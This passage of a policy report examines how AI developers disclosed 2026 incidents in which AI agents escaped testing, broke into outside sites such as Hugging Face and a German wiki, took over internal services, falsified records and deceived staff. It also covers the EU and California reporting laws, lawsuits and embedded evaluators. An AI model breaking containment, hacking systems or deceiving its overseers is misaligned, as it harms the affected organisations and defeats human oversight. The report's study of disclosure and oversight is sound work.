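| OpenAI model in an Irregular test | Unclear | OpenAI, by 5 August | Unclear | No; EU duty arguable |
| Meta model in an Irregular test | Unclear | The Information, by 5 August | Unclear | No; EU duty arguable |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | A moderator, 2 June; OpenAI, apparently by 21 June | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 94 from the moderator; 75 from OpenAI | No; poor fit with the EU categories |
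| Fourth Claude break-in | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 9 September | 9 to 39 | No; EU duty arguable |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Unclear | Outside researchers, mid-September | Unclear | No; EU duty arguable |
| Gemini in an Irregular test | Google learned of it at the end of July | The Wall Street Journal, 18 September | About 50 | No; EU duty arguable |
| Wikimedia sites (OpenAI) | Wikimedia Foundation, date unclear | Wikimedia Foundation, early October | Unclear | No |
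| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Unclear | Anthropic, 9 October | Unclear | No |

Developers published first in four of the eleven cases, and three of those were Anthropic's. Affected organisations, outside researchers and journalists each published first in two cases, and AISI did in one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all faced much the same rules, so at least in 2026, a developer's willingness to publish seems to have depended more on the company than on the law.

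The delays look much shorter when the developer or tester published first, partly because outsiders have little time to expose an incident that a company publishes within a week. The incidents that outsiders expose therefore tend to be ones where the company waited, whatever its reasons.

The eleven cases are a small sample and are not independent. Irregular's tests account for five of the rows, and Willison suspects that the agents on Wikimedia's sites came from the same swarm as those on the German wiki, or from a similar swarm. Counting Anthropic's first three break-ins separately would raise the developers' share to six of thirteen. The list also leaves out some incidents, such as a breach involving Medicare that an OpenAI executive discussed at Australia's parliament in October.

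The biggest limitation is that the table includes only cases that became public, so it omits any incident that a developer noticed but told nobody about and that left no trace on anyone else's systems. The true delays are probably longer and the developers' true share of first reports is probably lower, because an incident known only to its developer counts only if the developer publishes it. The wiki researchers found their case because the agents had written on a site that anyone could read. Von Arx told Satter and Seetharaman, "We have no idea how much is out there."

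### What prompted companies to publish

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that a rival's disclosure matters, because Anthropic said OpenAI's announcement prompted the review. The announcement may also have made publishing less damaging for Anthropic, which could present its incidents next to a more alarming one. Its July post listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all favourable to Anthropic. Anthropic later withdrew much of its claim that its incidents were mainly operational failures, which was one of the four.

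By 5 August, three of Google's competitors had acknowledged similar break-ins, two of them in their own posts, and Anthropic had publicly urged other developers to check their tests. Google knew about its own incidents but said nothing for another six weeks. Rivals' disclosures therefore seem to better explain why companies, and perhaps Irregular, looked for incidents than why companies published them.

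Press inquiries explain when Meta and Google went public. The evidence for this is stronger for Google, because it had already decided not to publish, while Meta was still investigating. The Information relied on unnamed people who knew about the hack, and Willison presumes that the Wall Street Journal had a tip too. If these sources were employees, California's whistleblower section does not protect their disclosures to the press.

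The wiki and RubyGems incidents came to light because outsiders discovered them, and outside discovery also put pressure on OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. Official questions seem to have achieved less. Nolan reports that two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

The competing explanation is that companies were preparing for EU enforcement, which began on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic made their main announcements in the two weeks before that date, and OpenAI and Meta acknowledged further cases within days of it. A company that expects to tell officials about an incident gains less by hiding it from the public. Anthropic took six days to publish, close to the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

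Most of this timing can be explained without the disclosure laws. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach the day after discovering it, and Anthropic began its review two days later. Meta spoke after The Information had the story. AISI, which isn't a developer and had no deadline under the Act, took seven days to publish, so Anthropic's six days don't need a legal explanation. The Code's deadlines also don't apply to publication.

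Events after 2 August are harder to reconcile with the enforcement view. OpenAI stayed publicly silent about the wiki for another 33 days and Google about its three break-ins for another 47, and in both cases outsiders ended the silence. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were urging the AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves. The prospect of enforcement may have affected what companies told officials more than what they told the public. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

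## What regulators were told in private, July to December 2026

On 31 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public with two of the summer's biggest incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies were still sending information, and the officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

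Developers had rarely reported misbehaviour to an authority before the disclosure laws, so this was a change. But OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced this the next day, so the Commission can have known of OpenAI's role at most about a day before the public did. Anthropic had found its break-ins by 24 July and published them on 30 July, which gave officials a lead of at most six days. Foo gives no dates for the briefings and does not mention the warnings that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June, though officials could have done much more with those.

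It is hard to tell how much the AI Act had to do with the briefings. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) calls it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Nobody was killed or injured, and the Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches isn't binding. Still, the Commission could fine developers from 2 August, so a company unsure of its duty had good reason to tell officials anyway.

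An early notice can also contain too little information. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office later judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests for more.

### Did OpenAI report the German wiki?

In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki but would not say when, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

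Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and outside researchers published their findings on 4 September. If OpenAI reported the episode in June or July, officials knew about it weeks before the public did. If it reported only after 4 September, the researchers had in effect already informed the regulator.

OpenAI may not have filed a report on the wiki at all. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received "an incident report from OpenAI", without specifying which incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent something about the wiki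 that the Commission did not count as a formal report. The published accounts don't settle this, so the Commission's apparent confirmation of a wiki report should be treated more cautiously than the first news stories suggested.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the May incident involving OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, a software registry, and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. That seems likely, but if OpenAI doubts there was any attack, it would also see nothing to report under a broader reading.

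Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's reading, because the duty depends partly on which models are on the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions are available there.

### What has reached California

Public evidence does not show whether Cal OES has received a critical safety incident report. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked about this at the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES did not answer yes or no. Cal OES's public page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what people can submit but gives no count of submissions.

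There may well have been no mandatory reports, since at the end of November Fischer and Presta still knew of no breakout that had clearly met the state laws' definition. Companies could also report voluntarily, and SB 53 encourages developers to do so for incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, but nobody has said publicly that any company did.

California's legislators seem to have worked mainly from public sources. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing cites OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's announcement and a Politico article for its account of the incidents. Cal OES may have known more and kept confidential material from the committees. At the hearing, Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained that legislators were hearing about problems only after they had happened.

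Less is known about the summaries of risks from internal use. A company on the default three-month schedule should have sent two by the time of the hearing and a third by early December. Snow said in August that Cal OES "can receive" the summaries and that they "will assist" its cybersecurity centre in spotting patterns of risk. Neither phrase shows that any had arrived, but little can be inferred from the wording because Snow was describing how the law works and nobody asked about the summaries directly.

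According to CalMatters' transcript, Snow said the state's cybersecurity centre had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties under SB 53 after the summer's incidents, had scheduled further meetings, and was still writing its procedures for responding to a report. The law had been in force for more than seven months by then, so an earlier report might have reached an office that had not decided how to handle it.

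Some information reached governments by routes that the disclosure laws don't cover. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the company had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with government AI institutes, including those of the US and the UK.

### Three patterns

The table sorts the known cases by whether the discovery reached an authority and then the public, reached only an authority, or became public without any private notice. It counts notice to any government, because the same incident can be reported privately in one place and only publicly in another. For example, the Commission heard about the Hugging Face breach early, whereas Snow said California knew about the summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure.

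| Case | Private notice on the public record | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | OpenAI told the Commission before announcing its role | Private notice, then publication |
| First three break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic told the Commission before publishing | Private notice, then publication |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI emailed the Australian government about a month after discovering the breach | Private notice, then publication |
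| German wiki (OpenAI) | Accounts conflict, and none gives a date | Private notice in place of publication if a report arrived before 4 September; otherwise publication with no notice |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | The AI Office had no formal report a week after researchers published | Publication with no notice |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | None known | Provisionally, publication with no notice |
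| Fourth Claude break-in, Wikimedia sites, visa forms | None known | Provisionally, publication with no notice |
| UK government test | AISI, a government body, ran the test and published the results | Publication with no notice from a developer |

The Medicare case is the weakest example of private notice working well. An OpenAI agent had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and Fischer and Presta report that the company notified the Australian government by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The government was also the victim, so the email was more like Anthropic's calls to the companies its models had hacked than a report to a regulator.

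The provisional entries could easily be wrong. The Commission was already in contact with Anthropic when the company found its fourth break-in, and Anthropic may have mentioned it. Google may have told officials about the Gemini break-ins during the seven weeks when it told the public nothing. If so, that case would count as private notice instead of publication, at least until The Wall Street Journal contacted the company.

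In none of the known cases is a developer confirmed to have notified a regulator privately instead of publishing. The two developers known to have briefed the Commission also published within days. This is weak evidence against the worry that the laws are moving discoveries out of public view, because an incident reported only to a regulator would be missing from the table until someone made it public.

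Journalists can check incidents they already know about by asking officials, as Euractiv did with RubyGems. They can't count the others unless the authorities publish totals, and neither the AI Office nor Cal OES has done so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either office has received many private reports or none.

### The case for confidential reports

Security is the best reason to keep an incident report private at first. Arnold and Llerena describe how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. If a company announces such a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it, other attackers learn where to look. That justifies keeping the report private only until the flaw is fixed.

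Companies also have real secrets to protect. A useful report might reveal how a company trained a model, which safeguards it switched off and how it laid out its internal network. Arnold and Llerena accept that disclosure laws need clear confidentiality rules so that companies can trust them. But companies can overuse this protection. CalMatters (2025) described trade secrets as a common reason companies give for not sharing information about their AI models.

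Confidentiality may also encourage companies to report near misses that they would otherwise have told nobody about. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, and confidentiality reduces that disadvantage. They suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that looking for problems doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

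The US aviation scheme partly supports this, but NASA publishes a selection of pilots' accounts, and the AI rules have no equivalent. The AI Act's confidentiality protections also did not guarantee candour in the EU, where the AI Office found the companies' documents insufficient.

### The case against

Outsiders did much of the best work on the summer's incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked useful questions about the Hugging Face breach within days. Outsiders later found the agents' falsified records and the wiki posts. The AI Office would struggle to match all of this work with its own staff, and Cal OES would struggle more.

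Secrecy can also leave other companies exposed to the same problem. If OpenAI had told only the Commission, Anthropic might not have searched its old tests, and the companies its models had hacked might still not know. An official could in principle have sent other developers an anonymised warning, but SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to send one. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have clear power to warn the public and vulnerable companies.

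A confidential report is most useful if the agency that receives it can act on it. Limited authority is a stronger objection to confidential reporting in California than in the EU, because Cal OES, unlike the Commission, cannot restrict or recall a model. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports go to a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit.

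On balance, the arguments for confidentiality support a delay and some redactions better than they support indefinite secrecy. A security risk usually shrinks once someone fixes the flaw, and a company can remove trade secrets from a report before publishing it. The best argument for longer protection is that it encourages candour, but this applies mainly to near misses, which the laws mostly don't require companies to report. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 sets a date for making confidential incident reports public.

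### Summaries that may stop at the state

Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws limit officials' ability to share what they learn from companies' assessments of internal use. They find this confusing, because these assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. The federal government would usually lead on national security risks, since states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy to do so.

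In California's law, for example, the clause on sharing documents with other parts of government, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but does not mention the internal-use summaries. A separate clause restricts access to the summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know".

The law doesn't expressly forbid sharing the summaries, and a state lawyer could argue that a federal official with a good reason has a specific need to know. But legislators listed the documents that officials may share and left the summaries out, so a cautious office would probably not share them.

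This could matter for misbehaviour that falls short of a critical safety incident. Suppose a model repeatedly deceives its developer's staff, but the developer decides this does not show materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would have no duty to file an incident report. The behaviour might appear in its next internal-use summary, which Cal OES might then feel unable to send to the federal government. The EU has a clearer route for sharing such information, at least on paper. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

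Limiting who can read the summaries may make companies write them more frankly, and it helps keep information about an unreleased model's weaknesses from spies. But the summaries can't help protect anyone from a national security risk if the officials responsible for national security never see them.

### What California's first annual summary could reveal

Cal OES's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, could answer the question that Snow left open in August. It might also break the incidents down by legal category and state how many involved internal use, since the reporting form covers that. The law does not list what the report must contain, so its contents depend largely on Cal OES.

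A total of zero would be informative but hard to interpret, because it could mean that no qualifying incident occurred, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that one of them broke the law. Whatever the reason, it would not be very surprising. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, told CalMatters in 2025 that only three of the 13 companies in a recent study regularly produced incident reports.

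The summary won't identify the companies or models involved, so it will be hard to use as a warning: a business that relies on a particular model won't learn whether that model caused an incident. Because there are so few frontier developers, Cal OES might also publish little more than a number to avoid identifying anyone.

The law doesn't provide for the report to cover the internal-use summaries. The report may also omit the known incidents of 2026, because Cal OES considered the most serious of them not covered by the law.

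The most revealing result would be an incident that doesn't match any already made public. For example, if the summary described a model that had deceived its developer during internal use in March 2026, readers would have their first firm evidence of a discovery that was reported to a regulator but never made public, though they still wouldn't know whose model it was.

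## Investigations, proposed amendments and new company rules, August to December 2026

The first official sign of how many incidents outsiders had missed came from a lawsuit, not from California's reporting system. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice wrote that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. By then the public knew of roughly a dozen cases involving OpenAI's models.

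The difference may be less alarming than it looks, because the total is a poor measure of how serious the cases were. The Hugging Face breach would count as a loss of control, but so might an agent briefly reaching a blocked website. The total also comes from one side of a lawsuit. Still, it is the best evidence so far that a developer can know of many more failures than the public does.

### California's case against OpenAI

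By the end of September Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that his office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. In *Rob Bonta*, Cheng (2026) quotes him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

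Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, even an official with subpoena power got a total number of incidents but few details about them.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking an injunction, the surrender of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if it counted the people OpenAI misled instead. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation,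 but Cal OES had already said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

Bonta also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising close oversight of its tests, and that it failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. That framework is OpenAI's own safety policy, separate from the document it wrote for regulators. Until now, specific promises seemed to carry less legal risk in voluntary policies than in documents enforceable under SB 53. If Bonta wins, they will be risky in both. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully, or make their voluntary policies vaguer too.

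The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so no court had tested these claims.

### Federal, European and other state investigations

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes an investigation that began in the summer and reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is not known to have brought any charges so far.

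The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests in the autumn, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it does, it will probably have to take a position on whether the AI Act covers a developer's own tests of unreleased models, a question lawyers still dispute.

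Other states' actions are harder to connect to the escapes. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* implies that at least one other authority had subpoenaed the company over hacking before Bonta did, though this may have been the FTC. The largest group of state lawsuits concerns alleged harms to ChatGPT users, especially children, rather than the escapes. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued over these harms on 14 October.

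### Does disclosing an incident make a company a target?

Anthropic voluntarily searched its old tests, found break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, and published them. It now faces an FTC investigation and probably an EU one. Google decided not to publish similar break-ins by its Gemini model, and no comparable investigation of them has become public. A company lawyer comparing the two cases might reasonably advise against disclosing the next incident.

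| Company | How its incidents became public | Known official action over them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly through its own reports | FTC subpoena and demands for testimony; EU information request; reported plan for an EU investigation |
| OpenAI | Through Hugging Face, outside researchers and its own reports | FTC subpoena; EU information request; reported plan for an EU investigation; California subpoena and lawsuit |
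| Google | After a newspaper asked about them | None known |
| Meta | Through a news report | None known |

The pattern fits the argument that disclosure attracts investigators, but it is weak evidence. It covers only four companies, and the FTC did not name the other companies from which it had demanded testimony, so Google or Meta could be among them. The incidents also differed in severity, and officials may have started with the worst cases. OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents working together, and one of Anthropic's models uploaded malicious software that ran on real systems, whereas Google said that Gemini had stopped each time it realised its target was real.

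The usual reply is that a company suffers more if it stays silent and someone discovers the incident later. OpenAI's treatment partly supports this. Bonta accuses the company of not being open with regulators or the public, and cites attacks that OpenAI and third parties identified after July as evidence that the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated failure. California has sued OpenAI but is not known to have sued Anthropic, which published more of its incidents itself. Google's case is evidence against the argument, since Google stayed silent for about seven weeks and seems to have suffered little beyond bad press.

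The reply also depends on how likely discovery is. Outsiders could find the wiki posts because they were public, but deception inside a developer's own network may leave no evidence that they can see. Fear of later exposure therefore puts the least pressure on a developer when the public most depends on the developer to disclose what happened.

Companies kept disclosing incidents after investigations began. The FTC started its inquiry in the summer, and Anthropic published further incidents in September and October, while OpenAI published six in September. Nobody knows how many more they would have published without the legal risk. That risk may have a stronger effect on what companies tell investigators, because a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to hand over as little as it can. OpenAI's alleged refusal to describe the rest of its 80 incidents would fit this explanation, though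 it could have had other reasons.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

When outside researchers exposed the German wiki episode in early September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would set standards for disclosing such behaviour. It did so on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers the kinds of behaviour the company will report, how it will investigate and disclose them, and what each report will contain.

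The framework came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that OpenAI had seen in the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. This process could help with one of the main failures before the Hugging Face breach, which was that staff saw agents misbehaving but the leaders who later had to respond did not know about it.

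The framework also allows findings of misalignment to be published in a separate report at any time, without waiting for the next product launch and its system card.

But the framework is voluntary. OpenAI sets its own thresholds and deadlines and can change them, and no regulator can fine it just for missing one. Some of the behaviour in the first batch could have been nearly six months old, whereas California's deadline is 15 days and the EU's is five days for qualifying cyber incidents. A report made six months later can still help researchers understand how models fail, but it is probably too late to warn anyone whose systems an agent has entered.

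Bonta's lawsuit may give the framework some legal force. If a court accepts that OpenAI can mislead the public by failing to follow its own safety policy, the same reasoning could apply to a promise to disclose misalignment.

### How to repair the reporting laws

Most proposed changes start with the definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena want to base it on whether an event would change what officials or the public believe about AI risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also qualify. Developers would also have to report model theft even if nobody was hurt.

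This definition would easily cover the Hugging Face breach. It would probably also cover Google's break-ins, because they showed a failure of containment, even though Google said they did no harm. It might have required OpenAI to report in May, when its staff first saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

The main objection is that developers would have to file too many reports. They see unexpected behaviour constantly, and when Anthropic looked for further break-ins it scanned about 481 million transcripts. If one in a million contained something reportable, that search alone would have produced about 480 reports. Arnold and Llerena would address this by keeping the basic report short and requiring more demanding disclosures only for the narrower categories in today's laws. That seems workable, although "unexpected" would need examples or a severity scale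 to stop companies from interpreting it in very different ways.

**Periodic reports** would also make the volume easier to handle, because a developer could describe its near misses together every few months and report quickly only when officials or victims need to act. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company dealing with an urgent incident could send a simple notice first and a full account once the problem is under control. They also cite evaluation groups such as METR, which argue that regular reports reduce the pressure to rush a risk assessment before a release.

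Unreleased models need more attention, but extending the laws to cover them would not be enough. SB 53's duty to report incidents already covers them, and it still missed the Hugging Face breach. The larger gap is that developers don't have to publish transparency reports until they release a model.

Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company can reduce its duties by looking less carefully. SB 53 has this weakness. It requires a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, but largely leaves the assessment itself to the developer.

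Rulemaking power would let an agency change the definition of an incident without new legislation. California considered a more limited power. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A later Assembly analysis shows that by September the bill only let the Department of Technology advise legislators on whom the law should cover. Neither version would have let an agency add a new kind of incident.

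Companies could fairly worry that an agency with this power would keep adding requirements. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose a narrow power to refine incident reports and reports on unreleased models, plus the authority to investigate serious events. Bonta's dispute with OpenAI suggests that the authority to investigate is useful but may not produce quick answers.

**Protecting early reporters** is the most direct response to the deterrence problem, but probably the hardest to design. Arnold and Llerena suggest anonymous, combined reports. These would work better for minor failures than for a breach that everyone already associates with one developer.

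Lawmakers could also borrow from US aviation, where pilots who promptly report a mistake can avoid a penalty but the regulator can still investigate. Under a similar rule, an AI company that reported an incident before anyone else found it might receive a lower fine. But a waiver of SB 53's penalties would not have protected OpenAI from Bonta's lawsuit, which relies on other laws, and a state waiver couldn't bind the European Commission. A broader waiver could let a reckless company avoid responsibility by reporting promptly.

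### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, a month after announcing its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

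According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that might get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would be an improvement, because it covers harmless break-ins and doesn't require proof of deception. But it covers much less than Arnold and Llerena's definition. The wiki posts probably wouldn't qualify, since they appeared on sites that anyone could edit. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal services wouldn't qualify either, because those services don't belong to another organisation. The request also focuses on monitoring, which helps a company notice an incident but doesn't by itself ensure that anyone else learns of it.

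On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

Some people suspected that OpenAI's request would hurt its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, as saying that the cost of staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established developers. In 2025, when OpenAI was arguing for fewer state requirements, it had similarly written that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage companies often could not.

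The suspicion is reasonable, but most start-ups fall below SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds, so they would avoid the new costs unless legislators also lowered those thresholds. The burden would be heaviest for a fast-growing rival that had just crossed them. Kimura accepted that the rules might help OpenAI commercially and still be necessary.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who often criticizes OpenAI, welcomed the specific request. He thought it was useful for the company to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous even before it is released.

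The changes do not appear to have become law in 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web noted that it might be too late. On 4 September the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, described in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The leading developers would negotiate the framework together, and outside groups would verify it. The legislators said they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

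### Carnegie's plan for "trust but verify"

In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer led the writing. The guide describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

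Carnegie's writers argue that early choices about the law will shape how California manages AI risks for years. These choices include which companies the law covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort the information they receive about incidents. The writers also say California will need to build up independent evaluation, prepare for AI systems that automate AI research, and make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

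The law develops the first half of the bargain much more fully than the second. California receives developers' own summaries, without required audits or sample transcripts to check them against. Officials can sort these reports more efficiently, but legislators would have to change the definition of a reportable incident to cover those that companies don't have to report.

The report could still influence California directly, because Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since joined Cal OES. Carnegie also discloses that another writer has moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't discredit the analysis.

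### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Someone outside a developer's management could report misbehaviour first if they could see it happen. Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and some risks depend on how well a company monitors its models and responds to warnings.

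Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this work, but the incidents of 2026 support it. Several happened during internal tests, so an outsider with access only to the released model could not have seen them.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, drawing partly on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

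| Arrangement | People and time | Main subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, from October | Anthropic's risk assessments | METR publishes. Anthropic can require certain redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, including during internal use | Apollo publishes and can explain the limits of its work. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
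| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Transluce publishes, with the same powers for OpenAI |

Apollo seems the most likely of the three to report new misbehaviour first, because it will look for models subverting controls during OpenAI's everyday use of them. When Apollo found an early version of Claude Opus 4 scheming in 2025, the public learned about it from Anthropic's system card. Under the new agreement, Apollo can publish its own account. Transluce is more likely to find gaps in OpenAI's tests, which could explain why the company overlooked earlier incidents.

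METR's work at Anthropic has already shown that an evaluator can correct a company's public account. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the speed-up was significant but had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

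On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold in July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, but attributed this to expected rather than observed progress.

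METR was therefore the first to tell the public that the threshold might already have been crossed. It was disagreeing about risk, not reporting a misbehaving model, but the same access and publication rights could apply to an incident.

Redaction is the main weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but they at least know that something is missing, whereas they may never know that a confidential report to Cal OES exists.

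OpenAI's arrangements are weaker than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that short projects with limited scopes do not meet Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from other safety researchers. OpenAI's programme may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

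None of the state laws currently requires these arrangements, and Illinois's annual audits don't begin until 2028. A company can therefore decline to renew an agreement after an embarrassing report. Evaluators also need the company's cooperation, which may make them cautious even when they have the right to publish. METR and Redwood's investigators acknowledged that this kind of concern had affected their report on the Hugging Face breach.

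### Federal efforts to override the state laws

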